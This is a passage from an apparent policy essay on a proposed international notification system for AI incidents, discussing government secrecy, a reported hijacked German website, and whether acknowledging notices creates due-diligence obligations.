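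The United States gave allies no warning before the June 2026 order. It may be more willing to report a foreign company's agent than a dangerous flaw in an American model, which an enemy could exploit. The European Commission has not disclosed when it received OpenAI's report on the hijacked German website. Such secrecy is normal for a regulator, but a warning system needs people who are allowed to share incomplete information quickly.

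The arrangement would not penalize governments for failing to answer a notice, so they would answer mainly to get replies to their own. A notice could also trigger the duty of due diligence, which depends on what a state knows, so a government might avoid acknowledging one it did not intend to act on. The four powers could agree that an acknowledgement is not an admission of responsibility, but the recipient would still know what it had been told. An automatic receipt would at least show that the notice had arrived.
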